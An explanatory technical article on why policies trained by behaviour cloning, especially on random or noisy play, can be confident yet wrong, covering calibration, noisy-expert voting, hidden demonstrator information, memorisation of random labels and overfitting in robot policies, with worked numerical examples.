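# Why policies that imitate random play can be confident but wrong

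## What are behaviour cloning, random play and confidence?

Behaviour cloning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to imitate a demonstrator. A neural network learns from recordings to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation, and its predictions then control the agent. The network also assigns a probability to each prediction. A high probability is some evidence that the agent's action is right if the demonstrator was an expert at the task, but much weaker evidence if the demonstrator moved at random.

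### States, actions and the loss

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the standard terms, which come from reinforcement learning. A state is everything the agent needs to know at a given moment to choose an action, such as a robot's joint angles or the pixels of a game screen. An action is one choice, which is discrete if it comes from a finite list (left, right, jump) and continuous if it is a real number, such as a steering angle. A policy is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each state, written π(a | s). Here the rule is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and a policy produced by behaviour cloning is called a clone.

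Take a robot on a grid that can go left, right, up or down. The last layer of its network produces one score per action, say 2, 1, 0 and 0. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Now suppose the demonstrator went left in this state. The loss for that one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to left, −ln 0.61, or 0.49. Had the demonstrator gone down, the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.49. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all M recorded pairs as small as possible:

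L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ, θ)

This is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the same loss but replaces the state with a history of observations and adds a task condition, such as a written instruction, as an input. Neither version has a term for reward or for what happened next. The loss falls as the probability of left rises, even if left was a terrible move. Behaviour cloning treats the recorded action as the correct one because, according to the textbook, it "operates under the assumption that the expert acts optimally", which is false for random play.

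Continuous actions need a different output. The network can produce the mean and width of a bell curve over possible actions, or it can produce a single action and learn by minimising squared error, the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. Many recent robot policies use diffusion or flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into an action over several small steps, and different noise gives different actions. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments with SmolVLA, a model that takes ten such steps to produce a chunk of 50 consecutive commands, each with seven numbers.

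### Where the recordings come from

Behaviour cloning traditionally learns from expert demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a known task, often many times. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) collected 100 demonstrations for each of 18 tasks on a simulated desk with a sliding door, a drawer and some buttons. The demonstrations totalled about an hour and a half of data.

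Lynch and colleagues then compared these with human play, in which a person operates the robot freely with no assigned task. They write that play is "not arbitrary behavior, nor 'random' actions". On their account, the operator pictures a state to bring about next (the ball in the cup) and picks one of the ways of getting there (place it, toss it, bounce it). People who see a button, for example, tend to press it. For the same collection time, human play reached 4.2 times as many regions of the space of possible interactions as the expert demonstrations did, and 14.4 times as many as random exploration.

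A more recent experiment compared the two on hardware. In *PlayPolicy*, He, Dou and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from minutes of human play with a cube in a robot hand, then ran it without giving it the target orientation. It still brought the cube within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of the target in 54.1% of trials. A random walk that turned the cube at the same average speed did so in 17.5%, and a random walk of the finger joints never did. As He and colleagues write, "Goal-agnostic behavior is not unstructured behavior." In their conclusion they call the hardware results provisional, pending a fixed protocol and error estimates, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap is wide, and because the average speeds matched, it can't be explained by the cloned policy simply moving the cube more.

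In the literature, "play" can also mean behaviour generated without a human. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 85 simulated datasets for agents that learn to reach goals from fixed recordings. Scripts and trained policies generated the data, and randomness enters at a different level in each kind of dataset.

| Dataset | Description by Park and colleagues | What chance decides |
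|---|---|---|
| "navigate" (mazes) | "a noisy expert policy" that crosses the maze "by repeatedly reaching randomly sampled goals" | where to go next, plus some noise |
| "play" (robot arm) | "non-Markovian expert policies with temporally correlated noise" | which object to handle and what to do with it, plus some noise |
| "explore" (mazes) | "random exploratory trajectories": a trained low-level policy receives "random directions re-sampled every 10 steps", and heavy noise disturbs its actions | the direction of travel, and part of every movement |
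| drawing data | "a random policy that keeps drawing arbitrary shapes with random brushes" | everything |

"Non-Markovian" means that the script's next action depends on what it did earlier as well as on the current state. "Temporally correlated" noise drifts from one step to the next, while ordinary noise jumps. The scripted arm moves competently. In one environment, it picks up a random block and sets it down in a random place, but it does both skilfully.

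The "explore" data are less random than they look. The random directions go to a walking policy already trained by reinforcement learning, so the recordings show a four-legged robot with a working but heavily disturbed gait and no particular destination. Policies cloned from these data almost never reach their test goals, but the data still contain a good deal of structure about how to move legs.

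Random play, strictly defined, is recorded behaviour whose actions came from chance rather than from pursuing the task later used to test the policy. The drawing data fit this definition completely, while the "explore" data fit it only in the choice of direction. Human play does not fit it at all, so the success of a policy cloned from human play is no evidence that a policy cloned from random play would do well.

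### Measures of confidence

A clone's confidence is a number computed from its own output. The simplest measure is the top probability, which is 0.61 for the robot on the grid. The margin is the gap between the top two probabilities, here 0.39. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how far the probability spreads over the actions. It is zero when one action has all the probability and greatest when all actions are equally likely, so high entropy means low confidence. The grid robot's entropy is 1.05, against a maximum of 1.39 for four actions.

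All three measures suit discrete actions. They also apply to many vision-language-action models, which are large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Some of these models divide each dimension of movement into a fixed set of values and predict one value, or token, per dimension, much as a language model predicts a word. *SentryVLA* (2026) includes top probability, margin and entropy over such tokens among its measures of uncertainty. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the top probability from each dimension into one score.

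Log-likelihood, ln π(a | s), is the training loss for one action with its sign reversed. It has the advantage of being defined for any action, discrete or continuous. For continuous actions, however, the network gives a probability density rather than a probability, since any exact steering angle has probability zero. Densities can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at about 4. Densities can therefore be compared with each other but not read as percentages.

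Entropy is harder to use when actions are continuous. The entropy of a bell curve is ½ + ½ ln(2π) + ln σ, which depends only on the width σ. Designers sometimes fix σ in advance, which makes the entropy the same in every state and therefore uninformative. A network trained with squared error to output a single action has no width to examine. Flow-matching policies do represent a full distribution, but computing an exact likelihood from one takes too much computation to be practical when actions have many dimensions, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026). The usual workaround is sampling. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes one version, which draws a batch of action chunks for the same state, sorts them into histogram cells at each future time step, and computes the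 entropy of the histograms.

Disagreement in an ensemble works for both kinds of action. Researchers train several clones on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights, and measure how far their predictions differ. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), for example, uses five clones that each predict steering and speed control for a car, and scores an action by the variance of their predictions along that action's direction.

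Disagreement and entropy measure different things. Suppose two ensembles, each made of two clones, choose between left and right. In the first, both clones give each action 50%. In the second, one clone gives left 90% and the other gives it 10%. The averaged forecast is 50–50 in both ensembles, so its entropy is 0.69 in both. Römer and colleagues isolate disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the individual clones from the entropy of the averaged forecast, which gives zero for the first ensemble and 0.37 for the second. Both clones in the first ensemble forecast that the demonstrator's choices vary, which is demonstrator randomness (aleatoric uncertainty). The clones in the second make different forecasts because the data were not enough to determine which is right, and this is model ignorance (epistemic uncertainty).

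Keller and colleagues note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions. Clones can therefore make the same mistake, which a measure of their disagreement will not detect.

### Correct actions and successful attempts

The loss fits a clone's probabilities to the demonstrator's next action, so the clone's confidence is about what the demonstrator would do next. People who deploy the clone usually care instead about correct actions or task success. An action is correct if it is best, or tied for best, for the task at hand. Task success is judged over a whole attempt, by whether the robot reached the goal.

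The accuracy of individual steps can be higher or lower than the success rate on the whole task. If a job takes 100 steps, each step is correct with a probability of 99%, and any mistake is fatal, then the robot finishes only about 37% of the time. In a forgiving maze, an agent can take several wrong turns and still arrive. One mistake also tends to lead to others. A slightly misaligned grasp gives the robot a view of the scene that no recording contains, which makes its next prediction worse. This is one reason why Gao and colleagues caution that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the robot acts on its own. Zollo and Zemel state explicitly that training ties token probabilities to the immediate action and not to the outcome of the episode. They therefore use the averaged probability as a stand-in for the chance of success and test how well it works.

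### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If C is the confidence and Y is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), perfect calibration means that P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c. For example, events given 80% confidence happen 80% of the time. Zollo and Zemel take Y to be task success, but the formula also works for a correct action or a match with the demonstrator. A policy can be well calibrated for one event and badly for another, so a claim of calibration means very little unless it specifies the event.

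Expected calibration error measures the departure from this ideal. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate in each bin, weighting each bin by its size. Zero is perfect. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all predictions, and lower is better. It rewards both calibration and confidence that moves away from the overall average in the right direction. The negative log-likelihood of the outcomes is similar but penalises confident failures more heavily. A failed attempt at 99% confidence scores 0.98 on the Brier score, which has a maximum of 1, and 4.6 on the negative log-likelihood, which has no upper limit.

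Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct cases above incorrect ones, regardless of the absolute confidence levels. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Keller and colleagues point out that the ranking may be all that matters for some purposes, such as referral, where a robot hands its most uncertain situations to a human or a stronger policy.

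A well-calibrated clone can still have poor discrimination. For example, a clone that assigns 60% confidence to each of ten predictions and gets six right has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. Its discrimination is only 0.5, because every comparison between a correct and an incorrect prediction is a tie, so its confidence can't be used to find the four mistakes.

A second clone also gets six out of ten right, but it reports 95% confidence on the six correct predictions and 90% on the four wrong ones. With one bin for each value, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90, or 0.39. With all ten predictions in a single bin, it drops to 0.33, so the figure depends partly on the choice of bins. The Brier score is also about 0.33, worse than the first clone's. Yet the second clone's discrimination is perfect, and a rule of asking for help below 92% would catch all four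 mistakes without flagging any correct predictions. Relabelling 95% as "right" and 90% as "wrong" would completely correct its confidence on these ten cases, but no relabelling can help the first clone, because its confidence takes only one value.

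## What does a cloned policy's confidence estimate?

With unlimited recordings and a network flexible enough to fit them, behaviour cloning produces a policy whose action probabilities equal the demonstrator's. The clone's confidence in an action is then how often the demonstrator took that action in that state.

### The minimum of the loss

Take a single state s, and let d(a | s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a there. As the recordings grow without limit, the average loss in that state approaches

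−Σ d(a | s) ln π(a | s)

This sum is the entropy of d, which training can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between d and π, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the loss is lowest when π(a | s) = d(a | s) for every action.

Suppose the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time and right 30%. A clone that gives left 70% has an average loss of 0.611. At 90% the loss is 0.765 and at 50% it is 0.693, so the loss penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence about the demonstrator. (Squared error behaves differently. Its minimum is the demonstrator's average action, which is a poor choice if half the recordings steer left around a pillar and half steer right.)

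A perfect clone is therefore calibrated for matching the demonstrator's next action, but not necessarily for any other event. For example, suppose a demonstrator turns left at a junction 95% of the time because the robot's charger is there. If the owner later sends the clone to fetch an object, it still turns left with 95% confidence, wherever the object is. It will nearly always go the wrong way if the object is on the right and the correct way if it is on the left.

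If random play chooses evenly among four actions, a perfect clone gives each action a probability of 25%. Its loss is ln 4, or about 1.386, and further training can't lower it. This clone is useless but not confident. Confident errors require another cause, such as too few samples, patterns in the supposedly random play, or information that the clone doesn't receive.

Even when the demonstrator is always right, a policy with lower loss can be wrong more often. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, give an example with three possible answers, two of them correct, and a demonstrator who flips a coin between the correct ones. Training can select the true policy (½, ½, 0) or any of a large family of policies that give 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. If each question appears only once, some policy in that family gives 5/8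 to the recorded answer for every question. Its loss is 0.47, against 0.69 for the true policy, so training selects it, and it then answers wrongly a quarter of the time. Enough repeated questions would reveal the coin flip, but the loss on each example depends only on the probability given to the recorded answer, not on how the rest is divided. Conversely, a policy can match the demonstrator's reward without matching the demonstrator's distribution of actions, according to *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025).

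### Demonstrators with hidden information

Demonstrators often act on information that is missing from the clone's input. Write h for what only the demonstrator can see. Since the clone receives only s, the best it can do is to average over h:

π(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) d(a | s, h)

Drawing an action from this average is equivalent to guessing h according to its odds and then acting as the demonstrator would have after observing it. The clone's behaviour doesn't show that h was guessed. Training also gives the clone no incentive to find out what h is. If the demonstrator already knew the route and never checked a map, the recordings contain no map-checking, and a perfect clone gives that action a probability of zero.

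The demonstrator's advantage can also be a skill. A driver who can tell at a glance whether a gap is wide enough doesn't slow down to check. A clone of that driver also learns not to slow down, even if its network judges gaps badly from the same view. A demonstrator with less information than the clone causes a milder problem. Someone who has to open every drawer to find a tool teaches the clone to open every drawer, even when its camera already shows where the tool is.

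*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the problem to two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the recordings without seeing the prize's location gives each box 50%, which is a fair forecast. It then picks a box and predicts what is inside. In the recordings, the expert's choice was always followed by the prize, so the model predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the true chance is still 50%.

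Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence about the prize, which would be valid if an informed expert had chosen the action, but the model chose it at random. The correct calculation updates only on what happens after the action. The problem occurs only in models that take their own past actions as input, as many robot policies do, and it shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact.

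Language models that learn from a better-informed teacher show similar problems. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about small details in large images. The teacher was a copy of the model that received an enlarged crop of the relevant region, which took up a median of 68% of the teacher's visual input but 1.1% of the student's. Four published student models answered yes to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. They also zoomed in less often. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, while the students used it on between 7% and 59%. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the same averaging over indistinguishable inputs. Answering at once doesn't depend on the details of the image, so the student learns it intact, while the answers that do depend on those details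 are averaged together.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined confidence that a model states in words. In one experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model learned to answer science questions by matching a copy of itself that had seen an expert demonstration. Its average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%, and its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so training reduced its overconfidence from 59 points to 48. Both experiments used distillation, in which a student model generates text and training pulls its probabilities towards a teacher's. Plain cloning from recordings uses a different loss on different data, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its size in a cloned robot policy.

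The mismatch disappears if, given the clone's observation, the demonstrator's extra information doesn't affect the action. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that this condition is sufficient for a student to be able to match its teacher exactly. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains robots to search for objects indoors, moves towards that condition by replacing an expert that has every target's location from the start with one that must discover what each room contains.

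Evenly random play meets the condition because its actions don't depend on the hidden information or anything else. Play with randomly chosen goals does not meet it. For example, in the robot-arm data of *OGBench*, a script picks a block at random, and the clone can't see which one. At the start, the clone's probability should spread over the blocks. Once the arm is close to the red block, almost every recording from that position continues to the red block, so the clone's confidence in that movement should approach 100%, even if the user wants the blue one. This prediction follows from the averaging formula, though Park and colleagues did not test it. It shows that randomness in the data can produce confident errors however much data there is.

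### A demonstrator who is right some of the time

A lot of real data lies between expertise and chance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, model it with a noisy expert, who picks an action evenly at random with probability ρ and otherwise acts optimally. With K possible actions and a single correct one, the probabilities are

correct action: (1 − ρ) + ρ/K  
each wrong action: ρ/K

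Suppose there are four actions and the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random 90% of the time (ρ = 0.9) and correctly otherwise. The correct action then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325, and each wrong action has 0.225. A perfect clone reproduces these probabilities in every state. If it always takes its most probable action, it is always right, but its confidence is only 32.5%. Uniform noise in the demonstrations therefore makes the clone *under*confident about correctness by 67.5 percentage points.

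If the clone instead draws its actions from its probabilities, it is right only 32.5% of the time, the same as the demonstrator. But its confidence has perfect discrimination, because it gives every correct action a probability of 32.5% and every wrong action 22.5%. Anyone who knows ρ can remove the noise exactly by subtracting ρ/K from each probability and dividing by 1 − ρ. For the correct action this gives (0.325 − 0.225)/0.1 = 1. At ρ = 1 the calculation fails because it divides zero by zero. All four actions then have a probability of 25%, and the recordings don't show which one is correct.

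Designers can adjust the temperature τ to move between drawing an action and always taking the most probable one. The usual method divides the network's scores by τ before the softmax. Setting τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values concentrate them on the most probable action. At τ = 0.1, the correct action in the example rises from 32.5% to about 93%. *Transcendence* defines temperature by applying the softmax to the probabilities themselves, which gives 48% at the same setting, but both versions approach 100% as τ approaches zero. Lowering the temperature adds no information, since it would raise the top action's probability just as much if that action were wrong.

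Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove four propositions about when a clone can outperform everyone in its training data. All four assume unlimited data and demonstrators who contribute equally in every state.

At τ = 1 the clone can't beat its best demonstrator, because its probabilities are the average of the demonstrators' probabilities and so its expected reward is the average of theirs. The next proposition is that the clone beats the best demonstrator at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always taking the clone's top action does. That condition holds for the noisy expert whenever 0 < ρ < 1.

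The last proposition concerns specialists, each optimal in one part of the state space and random everywhere else. With ten specialists and four actions, the correct action gets probability 1/10 from the specialist in that area plus 9/10 × 1/4 from the others, which is again 0.325. If the test covers all ten areas evenly, each specialist alone is right 32.5% of the time, but the most probable action of the clone trained on all ten is always correct. The clone in effect takes a vote of the specialists, in which the random votes spread evenly over all the actions and the optimal specialist's vote decides the result.

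### Chess players and simulated experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, limiting each network to games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received the moves as text, but not the rules or a picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

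At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the network with a cap of 1500 did not outperform the players in its data. The proposed explanation is that weaker players make more varied mistakes. A player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy version of one rated 1500, while a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. In support, the researchers found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating cap rose. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions, which occur just once.

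Chess also departs a lot from the noisy-expert model, in which the top action is always right. In games played by the network with the 1000 cap, its move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time at the lowest temperature, up from 22.6% at τ = 1. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. Avoiding an occasional blunder seems to have mattered more than finding the best move. All the players were trying to win, so the experiment is not evidence about recordings of mostly random play.

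In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text from 100 such experts. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

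A 20% success rate would be worse than chance on the four-way grid, and the correct action would lose the vote. It was enough here because there were many possible wrong answers and the experts rarely gave the same one. The number of experts mattered as well as the amount of text, because an expert with a false belief repeats it, so a thousand sentences by one misinformed expert count as one vote. The same should apply to a script for random play with a fixed quirk, however long it runs.

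### How many visits a majority vote needs

With limited data, the correct action may lose the vote by bad luck. To find how many visits to a state make this unlikely, we can compare the correct action with one particular wrong action over n visits by the noisy expert. Each visit scores +1 if the expert chose the correct action, −1 if it chose that wrong action, and 0 otherwise. The expected score per visit is the gap between the two actions' probabilities, (1 − ρ + ρ/K) − ρ/K = 1 − ρ. The wrong action can tie or win only if the total score is zero or less.

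Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of bounded independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it puts the chance of a tie or loss at no more than exp(−n(1 − ρ)²/2). There are K − 1 wrong actions, and the chance that at least one of them ties or wins is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). Setting that sum equal to a tolerated failure rate δ gives

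n = 2 ln((K − 1)/δ) / (1 − ρ)²

For four actions, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this is 200 × ln 60, or about 820 visits.

| Share of random choices (ρ) | Probability of correct action | Probability of each wrong action | Visits for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 819 |
| 0.95 | 0.2875 | 0.2375 | 3,276 |
| 0.99 | 0.2575 | 0.2475 | 81,887 |
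| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | no number suffices |

The bound is conservative, since approximating the scores with a bell curve suggests that about 240 visits are enough at ρ = 0.9. But the number of visits needed does grow with 1/(1 − ρ)². *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) proves that any method of finding the winner of a plurality vote from a sample needs a number of votes that grows with the inverse square of the margin. Comparing actions in pairs, as above, is also a good approach. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, found pairwise comparison more efficient than comparing each option with all the rest when searching for a distribution's most likely value.

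According to the formula, being 95% sure of the top action in all of 100 states at once takes about 1,740 visits to each state, only about double the number for a single state. The harder part is visiting every state that often. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a real network has to pool votes from similar situations, and the formula is then only a rough guide.

Long tasks make useful visits rare. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the noisy expert over a task of H steps and proves that, in the worst case, the number of recordings needed to match the clean expert grows as 1/(1 − ρ)^H, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. For example, in a task where one mistake ruins everything after it, an expert with ρ = 0.9 acts without noise for ten steps in a row only once in ten billion attempts, so states near the end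 of the correct path hardly ever appear in the data.

They also ran such a task, adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with the intermediate results written out. Each of the noisy expert's steps had a 20% chance of being corrupted, and after the first error every later step was corrupt too. Cloning learned fastest of all the methods from a clean expert, but it learned nothing from the noisy one, even after more than a million demonstrations. Two standard methods, which sampled the student's actions from its probabilities and then asked the same noisy expert about the states it reached, also learned nothing. Two new variants, in which the student always took its most probable action, achieved perfect accuracy.

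### Errors that do not cancel

The vote works because evenly random errors cancel, and real errors may not. Let ν(a) be the probability of action a when the expert acts at random. The correct action's lead over a wrong one is then

(1 − ρ) + ρ(ν(correct) − ν(wrong))

The lead is positive only if the noise's probability of producing the wrong action, minus its probability of producing the correct one, is less than (1 − ρ)/ρ. This limit shrinks as the data become more random. At ρ = 0.5 it is 100 percentage points, so no bias in the noise can put the wrong action ahead. At ρ = 0.9 a bias of about 11 points is enough to do so, and at ρ = 0.99 about one point is enough.

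Suppose up is the correct action, ρ is 0.9, and the random choices go left 35% of the time and up 20%. The clone then gives left a probability of 31.5% and up 28%, so its top action is wrong, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. With even noise, the clone's top action was always correct, yet its probability was only one percentage point higher, at 32.5%. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of left in the uneven case rises to about 75%.

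A bias that appears only in some states can do the same damage even when most of the recorded actions are correct. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the rule of taking the most frequent action. In a single state, the rule's chance of error falls exponentially with the number of recordings, as long as the correct action makes up more than half of them. With several states, the rule can fail even with unlimited data, because the wrong actions may be concentrated in a few states. In the paper's construction, five out of six recorded actions can be correct while the clone still chooses wrongly in a fifth of the situations it meets.

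People often make the same mistakes, since beginners tend to share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still outperform its sources if each expert writes mostly about what they know, because informed answers then outnumber the shared mistakes on each topic. A model that imitates random play doesn't benefit in this way, because what a random demonstrator knows doesn't affect which states it visits.

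It may also be impossible to tell from the recordings which case applies. Sriraman and colleagues point out that if the noise is unknown, there may be no way to identify what the expert would do without it. They avoid the problem by assuming that the expert always picks the same action in a given state and that the noise is limited and spread thinly over many actions. Suppose a demonstrator goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. Left may be correct, with 80% of the choices made evenly at random, or right may be correct, with a fault in the controls forcing the robot left 60% of the time. Both explanations predict exactly the same recordings, so a perfect clone has 60% confidence in left either way.

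## Why is a policy cloned from random play confident at all?

A perfect clone of evenly random play would give each of four actions a probability of 25%, but four things can make a clone more confident than that. The network may memorise individual recordings. The recorded actions may persist from one step to the next. The demonstrator may habitually favour one action everywhere. The clone may also reach states unlike any in its data. Training on more random play can in principle prevent memorisation, but it has no effect on persistence or habits and only a limited effect on unfamiliar states.

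### Memorising a single visit

When the states form a finite list, the behaviour-cloning loss has an exact minimum, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, write as a ratio of counts. Let N(s) be the number of times the recordings visit state s, and N(s, a) the number of times the demonstrator took action a there. With K possible actions, the solution is

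π(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s) if N(s) > 0  
π(a | s) = 1/K if N(s) = 0

The even split in unvisited states is a convention. The loss doesn't depend on what the policy does there, so any other split would fit the recordings equally well.

After one visit to a state, the clone gives the recorded action a probability of 1, even though the demonstrator picked it by chance. With four equally likely actions, a second visit repeats the first action a quarter of the time, which leaves the top probability at 1. Otherwise, the two recorded actions get a probability of 0.5 each. The expected top probability after two visits is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625.

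| Visits to the state | Expected top probability | Chance that the top action is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.625 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 25% |
| unlimited | 0.25 | 25% |

The last column never changes because the most frequent action in a random sample is equally likely to be any of the four. The overconfidence after n visits is roughly 0.51/√n, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

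If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, enough data removes the false confidence entirely. But when the states are camera images, a robot's recordings contain about one visit per state, however long they run. The policy's confidence then depends on whether the network pools similar states or memorises each one.

A network that memorises its training data is overconfident even when predicting the demonstrator's actions. Suppose it always gives 97% to one action and 1% to each of the other three. Its average loss on the training data is −ln 0.97, or 0.03. On new random recordings, its favoured action matches the demonstrator's only a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.75 × 4.61, or 3.46. Giving 25% to each action would score 1.39 on both. Designers can therefore easily detect this kind of overconfidence by testing the network on recordings held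 back from training.

### Networks trained on random labels

The closest experiments come from image classification, where researchers replace the label of every training image with a random one. A network trained on these labels is in the same position as a clone of random play, because each input has one arbitrary answer and there is no pattern to find. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that deep networks reach zero training error on a variety of datasets labelled this way but do not generalise at all.

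In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) gave random labels to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained 20 networks on the same labels from different starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident and disagreed more with each other as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The same happened, more strongly, when random pixels replaced the photographs.

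The label a network predicted for a given unseen image depended on its starting weights, and across many networks with different starting weights, the predicted labels were spread evenly over the ten classes. Averaging the predictions of many such networks should therefore give each class a nearly equal probability, even though each network is confident on its own. An ensemble of clones can detect confidence that comes from memorisation, because the clones make different predictions for inputs that lie between the memorised examples. The experiment used photographs rather than robot observations, but behaviour cloning with discrete actions uses the same loss.

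Networks did not need more passes through a larger dataset to memorise it. Attri and Guth fitted a curve to the number of passes a network needed to get 95% of the random labels right, which gives about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for the full 50,000. The size of the network limited how much it could memorise. The width needed to memorise random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so each doubling of the data required a network about a third wider. More random play can stop a network from memorising, but only once there is more data than the network can store.

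The alternative is to stop training early. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Their network first learned to predict the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled images, and only later memorised the errors. They also proved that this happens in a simple linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, where, with probability Δ, each label is replaced by a coin flip. (This is the noisy expert with two actions and ρ = Δ.) At first, every example's gradient is about the same size. The gradients from the true labels share a common direction, while those from the coin flips mostly cancel. Once the classifier fits the correctly labelled examples, their gradients shrink, and the wrong labels dominate the rest of training.

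The proof covers any Δ strictly between 0 and 1, provided the clusters are tight and the input has somewhat fewer dimensions than there are examples. When the labels are purely random (Δ = 1), there is no common direction to learn first. In that case, stopping early can keep the prediction close to flat but can't make it correct.

Standard precautions against overfitting may not be enough. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) found that networks trained with 80% label noise tended to memorise the labels even with dropout, which switches off random units during training, or weight decay, which penalises large weights.

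### Why designers let robot policies overfit

People who train robots often keep training after the loss on held-out recordings begins to rise, because success on the task can keep improving long afterwards. They therefore forgo the obvious defence of stopping at that point. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced the effect in simulation, using scripts designed to move more like human demonstrators than earlier scripts did. They trained flow-matching policies on 30,000 episodes of one task and 10,000 of another. In both cases the held-out loss reached its minimum and then climbed, but the success rate generally did not fall. By the end of training, it was well above where it had been when the loss was lowest.

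In two tasks, policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000 episodes succeeded slightly less often than policies trained on 10,000 episodes from the same script. The difference was statistically significant and persisted in models with 540 million parameters, so limited network capacity is unlikely to explain it.

The loss is part of the puzzle. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a study of four kinds of policy on a low-cost robot arm, points out that the loss for diffusion and flow matching measures how well the network repairs a corrupted demonstration at every level of noise, not how good the final action is. As the network memorises its training actions, its repairs of unseen actions get worse while its output improves. The error of the output action is not a reliable substitute either. The policy with the highest action error in that study also had the highest success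 rate of the models trained from scratch. Park and Levine found that action error tracked success better than the flow loss did, but it levelled off while success was still rising.

Park and Levine also suggest that an overfitted policy finds the most similar recorded situation and repeats what the demonstrator did there. This would keep the robot close to paths the demonstrator took, and so prevent small errors from building up. They leave a quantitative test of this idea to future work.

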